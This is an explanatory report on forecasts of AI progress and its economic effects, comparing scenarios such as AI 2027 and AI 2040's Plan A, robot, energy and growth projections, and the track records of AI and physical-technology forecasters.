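In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the second possibility. They intended their scenario as a forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but thought it more likely than not to arrive later. In the scenario, AI agents speed up AI research during 2027, which leads to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

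In the scenario, the physical economy starts to change once AI research no longer needs people. In its darker ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where companies can build robot factories without the usual permits. AI designs the robots very quickly, but companies still have to buy and assemble equipment, so the leading AI company converts car factories. It expects to make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including humanoids, driverless vehicles and assembly equipment. By 2029, only a few human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy.

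In the more hopeful ending, robots become common in 2029, and fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive at about the same time. Fusion is the least convincing of these because, although superintelligent AI could design a better reactor quickly, someone would still have to build it and find out how long its walls last.

The robot figures are also very ambitious. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids at the end of 2030. The scenario reaches that rate two and a half years before then, though its broader definition of a robot makes the target somewhat easier to meet.

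### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 most of the same forecasters published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, about what governments should do instead. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. According to the project's announcement, it would have arrived in 2030 without government action.

Plan A calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction." It recommends the agreement and its rules, and predicts what would happen if governments adopted them, so 2040 is not its forecast for superintelligence. The growth figures are forecasts, but only for a world that follows the plan. The table separates recommendations from forecasts, using figures reported in Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, and in a review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*.

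| Year | What happens | Recommended or predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | The US and China declare their AI chips and pause new training | Recommended |
| 2030 | AI research restarts, with almost all of it public | Recommended |
| 2032 | The US limits itself to 80 million robots | Recommended |
| 2032 | The economy grows about 50%, and AI and robots do about 20% of work by value | Predicted |
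| 2033–2039 | US output grows just over 80% a year | Predicted |
| 2034 | The world has computing power equal to 60 billion H100 chips | Predicted, under recommended limits |
| 2035 | AI and robots do about 85% of work by value | Predicted |
| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable | Pause recommended |
| 2038 | The employment rate is 17%, down from 52% in 2033 | Predicted |
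| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move toward superintelligence | Recommended |

China's agreement is harder to classify. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan simply assumes a wise American government but tries to portray every other country realistically. China might accept because it shares American worries about losing control of AI and, being behind in the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

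The slowdown doesn't require either government to trust the other. Owners of large data centers declare their chips, inspectors check them, and by the end of the first year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Any chips that stay hidden still limit how long the slowdown can safely last. By one calculation, a secret project could produce a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade, so waiting much beyond 2040 would carry its own risk.

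Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects objections to the plan's politics. Some critics think China would never accept a deal that kept it in second place, and that the United States would never accept equality. The plan's authors don't expect it to happen either. According to Hamamoto, five of them put its chance at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a continued race at 25% to 50%.

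The predicted growth of 80% a year is extraordinary for a slowdown. At that rate, the US economy would grow about 60-fold from 2033 through 2039. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects 30% to 60% a year instead, and at 30% the economy would grow only sixfold over the same period. Binder's calculations, which include round-the-clock use and construction delays, show growth reaching 80% a year only if people consume nothing, and about 38% if they consume normally. Better technology in the 2030s might make up the difference.

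Plan A also gives people a great deal to spend. It divides most of the fees for using robots and computing power among American adults, paying each $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. With 270 million adults, the 2035 payments would total about $270 trillion. If US output grew 3% a year until 2031 and then followed the scenario, it would reach about $320 trillion in 2035. People would have to save most of their payments, or little output would be left for new factories. Plan A presents the exact sums as uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten's article gives $1.6 million for the same year.

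By the estimate in the section on robots, 12 million robots working at human speed could do half of America's physical work. If the country had 80 million in 2032, they should be doing far more than a fifth of all work, unless they were slow or did mostly low-value jobs. Factories could produce that many if they made 4 million in 2030 and quadrupled output in each of the next two years, the fastest growth the plan allows, but almost all of the robots would have to go to the United States.

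Companies would pay about $200,000 for a permit to own each robot. Even if the $60,000 factory robot described earlier worked as fast as a human, it would then take three years to pay for itself instead of eight months. The reviewer thinks permits would cost more, and expects the robot limit to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

Powering the plan's computers would require an enormous energy program. An H100, including its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 60 billion of them would need roughly 25 times as much electricity as the world uses today. Newer chips will need much less for the same work. If efficiency improved 40% a year from 2022, when the H100 came out, to 2034, the total would fall to about 13,000 TWh a year. Generating that much with solar would take nearly five times as many panels as the world had at the end of 2025. The world could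 install that many by 2034 if installations grow 20% a year, but this would leave far fewer panels for everyone else.

Estimates of employment also vary. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, report that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. Its authors have since revised it, which may explain why Hamamoto gives 17% for 2038. In the interview, Kokotajlo describes people living in new apartment buildings that robots put up within a few years. But he expects society to change more slowly than technology, because people will still think at their usual speed.

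The growth forecasts are less convincing than the recommendations built around them. Mowshowitz considers the forecasts overly optimistic but not crazy, and argues that the plan would still make sense if the economy grew much more slowly. That seems right for the agreement on AI research, since its purpose is safety, but the limits on robots would matter much less if physical industry took another 20 years to automate.

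### Scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's three scenarios cover only the years to 2030 and don't depend on a treaty. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet, whose effect is hard to find in economic statistics. The substantial one has a bigger effect than the railroad did. The extreme one has no precedent and probably requires AI that improves itself. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives these figures:

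| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI does in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% larger | Nearly 12% |

These scenarios distinguish between what AI can do and what people use it for. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies don't yet use it for all of that work, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

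The extreme scenario's 15% growth must come late, because a 32% gain over four years averages only about 7 points of extra growth a year. That gain also comes entirely from cognitive work, the only kind of work that the model by Korinek and colleagues automates. Once AI had taken over most office jobs, this source of growth would shrink. Growth could therefore surge around 2030 and then slow until robots were ready.

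The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also separates AI's abilities from its effects. It describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030, with five scenarios spread among them:

- AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn few organizations adopt it, while in Open Frontier many do, and it causes considerable job losses and harm.
- AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth people stay involved and find new jobs, while in Transformation Economy AI displaces many of them and much of the profit goes abroad.
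- AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Take-Off the economy grows substantially, but developers neglect safety as they race each other.

The office gives no probabilities and assumes that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against each scenario. Its pairs of scenarios show that AI's economic effects would still be uncertain even if we knew how capable AI will be in 2030.

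Longer forecasts differ even more. In the most favorable of four scenarios from the consultancy BCG (2026), the world economy grows about 5% a year until 2050, more than tripling in size, and low-carbon energy is plentiful. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, researchers discuss 10% growth by 2035 and joke that economists will find the number insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

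### Three dated paths

The fast path assumes that the software feedback loop works, that robots can do almost any physical job by 2031, and that governments approve construction quickly. The middle path starts from the "moderate" scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, in which AI runs laboratories with some supervision and robots can move around homes and do basic tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 47% chance of best matching the world in 2030. The middle path bases its later growth on an estimate from RAND, a US research institute, that an economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, when AI can fully replace workers than when it only assists them.

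On the slow path, AI keeps improving, but robots remain limited to narrow jobs and companies reorganize over decades. This would still be a big change. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI had stopped improving in mid-2026, it would have transformed society about as much as the internet did over 20 years.

In the table, † marks an inference from figures in this and earlier sections. The other entries include their sources. Growth means US GDP growth. Solar figures show total capacity and the cost of power at the plant. Robot figures for 2030 show the number of humanoids made that year.

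| Year | Field | Fast | Middle | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | AI research | Fully automated: AI Futures Project, without a deal | AI runs laboratories with some supervision: Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks: Government Office for Science |
| 2030 | Materials | New coolants and battery electrolytes on sale† | Customers testing them† | Existing materials get cheaper† |
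| 2030 | Robots | 5–10 million: Denain and Rivière, if demand surges | 1.2 million: Bank of America | 500,000: forecast reported by TechNode |
| 2030 | Energy | 8,200 GW of solar† | 6,900 GW† | 5,500 GW, at the IEA's projected pace† |
| 2030 | Growth | 15%: Korinek and colleagues, extreme | About 4%: Korinek and colleagues, substantial | About 2%: Korinek and colleagues, modest |
| 2035 | AI research | AI better than experts in nearly every field† | Fully automated† | People still set priorities† |
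| 2035 | Materials | Several reach mass production within five years of discovery† | New battery materials in mass production† | First products from AI-discovered materials† |
| 2035 | Robots | Over 100 million in use, doing about an eighth of physical work† | About 25 million, mostly in warehouses and factories† | Narrow jobs only: Brooks |
| 2035 | Energy | 21,700 GW of solar at $22 per MWh† | 13,400 GW at $26† | 8,200 GW at $31† |
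| 2035 | Growth | About 17%† | 4–5%: Moll and Imas's baseline | About 2%: Jones and Tonetti's slow version |
| 2040 | AI research | Chips and experiments are the main limits† | AI matches top experts in every field† | Mostly automated, but not accelerating† |
| 2040 | Materials | New alloys in engines and reactors† | New chip materials common† | New battery materials in mass production† |
| 2040 | Robots | More than half of physical work† | About a tenth† | Much warehouse work, but few repairs† |
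| 2040 | Energy | Total output at least four times the 2031 level: Binder's model, with full automation in 2031† | 23,900 GW of solar at $22, and the first fusion plants† | 10,900 GW at $28† |
| 2040 | Growth | About 35%† | About 6%, from RAND's average gap† | About 2%: Jones and Tonetti's slow version |
| 2050 | AI research | AI far beyond human ability† | AI better than experts in nearly every field† | AI does most routine research† |
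| 2050 | Materials | Molecular-scale manufacturing, if it is possible† | New alloys common† | First products from new alloys† |
| 2050 | Robots | Nearly all physical work† | Well over half† | Less than a quarter† |
| 2050 | Energy | Land and materials limit output more than labor does† | Fusion supplies a noticeable share of electricity† | 16,300 GW of solar at $24† |
| 2050 | Growth | Below its peak, as resources run short† | About 10%, as robots build factories† | 2–2.5%: Jones and Tonetti's slow version |

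The fast and middle robot entries from 2035 continue the two production cases from earlier. The solar entries assume that yearly installations grow 20% a year on the fast path and 10% on the middle path, and that costs follow a 20% learning rate. The fast path's growth in 2035 and 2040 matches the first and second doublings of energy output in Binder's model, though GDP might not grow at the same rate as energy. The entries for 2050 are little more than guesses, especially on the fast path.

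Different fields could follow different paths. AI research could follow the fast path while energy follows the slow one, for example if grid connections and permits remain as difficult to get as they are now. Each path therefore needs an early test in the field where it is most likely to fail.

The fast path depends first on AI research continuing to accelerate. Fully automating AI research by 2030 would require research to be moving at much more than twice its earlier pace by the end of 2028. If an assessment like METR's at Anthropic still finds only a doubling at that point, the world will no longer be on the fast path. An international pause on training, like the one in Plan A, could end the fast path sooner.

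Robots provide the best test of whether the world is on the middle path. If manufacturers deliver more than 3 million humanoid robots in any year before 2030, and most of them do paid physical work, the world will have switched to the fast path. If no robot on sale at the end of 2030 can reliably do basic chores in a home it has never seen, the world will have moved toward the slow path.

The first sign that the economy has left the slow path would probably appear in productivity statistics. US output per hour has recently grown 2.3% a year. If that growth averages more than 3.5% over any three years before 2035, with no recession just beforehand to explain it, the slow path will no longer describe the economy.

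## Why do forecasters disagree, and whose forecasts have held up?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while others put a similar-sounding milestone at around 2050. Much of this gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones, conditions and survey dates. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how strong the software feedback loop will be. Over the past two years, people who expected fast progress in AI have generally been closer to the truth, but forecasts of physical technology have a much more mixed record.

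### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project's current forecasts come from Lifland and colleagues. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains a recent change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He also interviews Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the forecasting group Sentinel. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

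| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a big deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
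| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
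| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

The experts' milestone is much harder to reach than the AI Futures Project's first milestone. To meet it, AI has to do at least 90% of the tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel has to agree that such a system exists. A company could replace all its researchers with AI years before the experts' milestone was met.

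Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI that could do all tasks but 2116 for AI that could fully automate all occupations, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be fairly close.

Forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, although OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some of their work. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AI reaches the milestone this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance overall by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

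The panel also answered before AI's most famous results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its experts and superforecasters expected AI to complete tasks of about 3.5 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Patel has since moved from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030.

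Median dates can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Suppose two people agree that AI will surpass experts in 2028 if the software feedback loop is strong and in 2045 if it is weak. If one gives the strong loop a 55% chance and the other 45%, their medians are 17 years apart. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by more than that, but Patel says they agree that the gap in their probabilities isn't huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

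Although the panel's dates are distant, it thinks AI will probably bring major change before then. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, and superforecasters gave about 65%.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, they shifted to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. A group's average forecast can change just because different people answer, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* explains, so it helps to follow individuals.

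The estimates below use two milestones, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. An automated coder is AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher, the first milestone in the previous table, is harder to build.

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
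| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

By the end of 2025, AI was progressing more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, even this figure relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. AI's speedup of research, which the whole scenario depends on, had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

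Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier because coding agents had improved. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they cut their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an automated coder, from succeeding at 80% of tasks that take a person three years to succeeding at 80% of tasks that take one year.

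Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method. Call the speedup that AI gives programmers u, so that u − 1 is the gain over working without AI. If the gain doubles every d months, the time until the speedup reaches a target U is

months = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 100% to 1,900%, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the coder would arrive in about November 2027.

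The three forecasters still disagreed about how slow progress might be. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would arrive by April 2030. Halstead gave the same chance of it arriving by 2050, and Lifland by 2070.

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the biggest change. It implied that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance. By this measure, AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Most of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues tried now put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

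It makes sense to change a forecast when evidence contradicts it this clearly. But much of the change rests on a single assessment of one company, and METR's range for the overall speedup went as low as 1.3. If the speedup was actually that low, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, the same as Lifland and colleagues' estimate for May, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

### Causes of the remaining disagreement

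Some forecasters extend recent trends. Others reason from earlier technologies, but they can still reach different conclusions. In about 2023, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise income growth. Richard Thaler asked why it should, when the internet and smartphones hadn't. Barry Eichengreen found faster growth between 2033 and 2053 plausible because earlier technologies had taken about that long to have an effect.

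Forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people and notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Lifland and Erdil differ partly for this reason. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025's scores about as well as those who expected it later, so high scores alone can't settle the disagreement.

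The choice of feedback loops matters most in forecasts of economic growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30. The two high estimates come from models in which AI can eventually do nearly all work. But Erdil, who helped build the model that gives 30 points, didn't expect growth that fast over the following ten years.

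Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is also about the software feedback loop. He sees too little evidence that AI could improve itself many times over with a fixed supply of chips, and gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI research is fully automated, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn, will then disappear quickly.

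Incentives and self-selection probably widen the gap between forecasts. Leaders of AI companies raise money from people who believe in fast progress, while academics can lose standing by making predictions that sound like hype. People who expect AI to change everything soon are also more likely to work on the subject and answer surveys about it. The survey that Epoch AI analyzed recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

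### The same date for AI, fifteen years apart on robots

People who agree about AI research can still disagree about the physical economy. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2029, and both define abundant robots as 420 million robots working at human speed, enough to do half of the world's physical work.

| Step | Short delays | Long delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
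| AI matches human researchers | 2029 | 2029 |
| Robots can do most physical jobs | 2 years later, in 2031 | 9 years later, in 2038 |
| Production that year | 10 million | 3 million |
| Growth in production | Doubles every two years | 25% a year |
| 420 million robots at work | 8 years later, in 2039 | 16 years later, in 2054 |

The fifteen-year difference comes almost equally from how long robots take to become competent and how long factories take to multiply. If new evidence convinced both forecasters that AI would match researchers in 2027, they would move their robot dates to 2037 and 2052 and still be fifteen years apart. To narrow the gap, they would need evidence about robots and factories, or about how much advances in AI would shorten those delays.

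### Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd, who had argued in a 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
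| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI can do with 80% success at the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
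| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

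The scoring has several limits. Some of the forecasts were informal, and Todd graded his own. The questions also aren't independent, because one unexpected improvement in reasoning models could raise scores in both mathematics and programming. Eighteen months is also a short test, and forecasters who were right while progress was accelerating may be wrong once the acceleration ends.

Forecasters in the survey Epoch AI analyzed erred in both directions, so the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is a little too strong. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one programming test and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. They were much less accurate about revenue and public concern. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue,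 but the result was $30.4 billion, and they expected about three times as much public concern about AI as there was.

Bold public predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions. That is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing claims. One of the misses is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The share at his own company has since passed 80%, so his error there was mostly one of timing.

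Over a longer period, forecasts of AI have missed in both directions, and a good record in one period doesn't guarantee accuracy in the next. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did much better. Their dates for 32 milestones looked roughly right overall when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked them about six years later. Experts and superforecasters later underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

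### Sixty years of physical forecasts

In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published one of the first large surveys of technology forecasts. About 80 experts answered several rounds of questionnaires. Between rounds, they saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise their own. The table lists some of their median dates.

| Development | Expected date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
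| Cheap, simple birth control | 1970 | Roughly on time |
| Automatic translation | Early 1970s | In wide use by the 2010s |
| A central store of information with wide access | About 1980 | The web provided something similar in the 1990s |
| People land on Mars | Mid-1980s | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | Mid-1980s | No plant sells power yet |
| Widespread robots for housework and garbage collection | Late 1980s | Not yet |

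The experts were too early on most of these, but they missed by less on information technology than on robots and energy. There was a similar pattern in a larger test. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later had experts judge the list, and they rated about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts as correct, compared with less than half in other fields.

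The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have held up better for computing than for the economy. For decades he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, a date that most people once found absurd but that now looks plausible. In 2001 he also argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024, growth passed that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

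Like Mokyr, Kurzweil replies that GDP misses much of the value of digital products. A smartphone far outperforms a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963, but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He also estimates, from the time Americans spent on Facebook, that it gave them $287 billion of value in 2020. This is a reasonable point about welfare, but it doesn't support the growth forecast, because if future AI creates value in the same way, it won't produce explosive growth in GDP either.

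Solar power is a major exception to the pattern of physical technologies arriving late. In 2009, when the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that in 2016 and had about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025. The IEA describes such projections as scenarios based on government policies rather than forecasts, but many people used them as forecasts. The IEA repeatedly assumed that yearly installations would stay roughly level, while falling prices kept attracting more buyers. Its 2025 outlook again projected fairly level installations, though this time the market has slowed.

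Fusion forecasts, by contrast, have been too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of operating a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. ITER's planners originally expected first plasma in 2016, but research there is now due to start in 2034. Part of the delay came from a lack of money, because Congress never funded the program it had called for. The fusion forecasts depended on funding, just as the AI Futures Project's dates depend on nobody slowing AI down.

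### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over?

Skill at forecasting AI probably carries over only to physical technologies that improve in a similar way. Solar panels and batteries already worked when their costs began to fall, and manufacturers made millions of small, identical units. Each year, manufacturers gained experience and buyers, and forecasters got new data. Extending the cost trend worked well, as extending trends has for AI benchmarks. A fusion program may take decades to build a single machine, so its planners get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

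Once a general-purpose robot works well enough, factories can produce it in large numbers, and its price should follow a learning curve. But nobody has one yet, and progress toward one could be uneven. Accurate forecasts of AI programming scores are therefore some evidence about how soon robots will get better software, but weak evidence about how soon they will be safe around people or have good enough hands.

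Past fusion and robotics programs relied on human researchers, so their delays may overstate how long the same work would take with millions of capable AI researchers. Materials tests and construction would still take time, and nobody has a track record of forecasting how much AI can shorten them.

Forecasters can soon start building a track record on robots. Erdil expects full automation to take until about 2040, but he predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Figure's towel-folding robots are still far slower than that.
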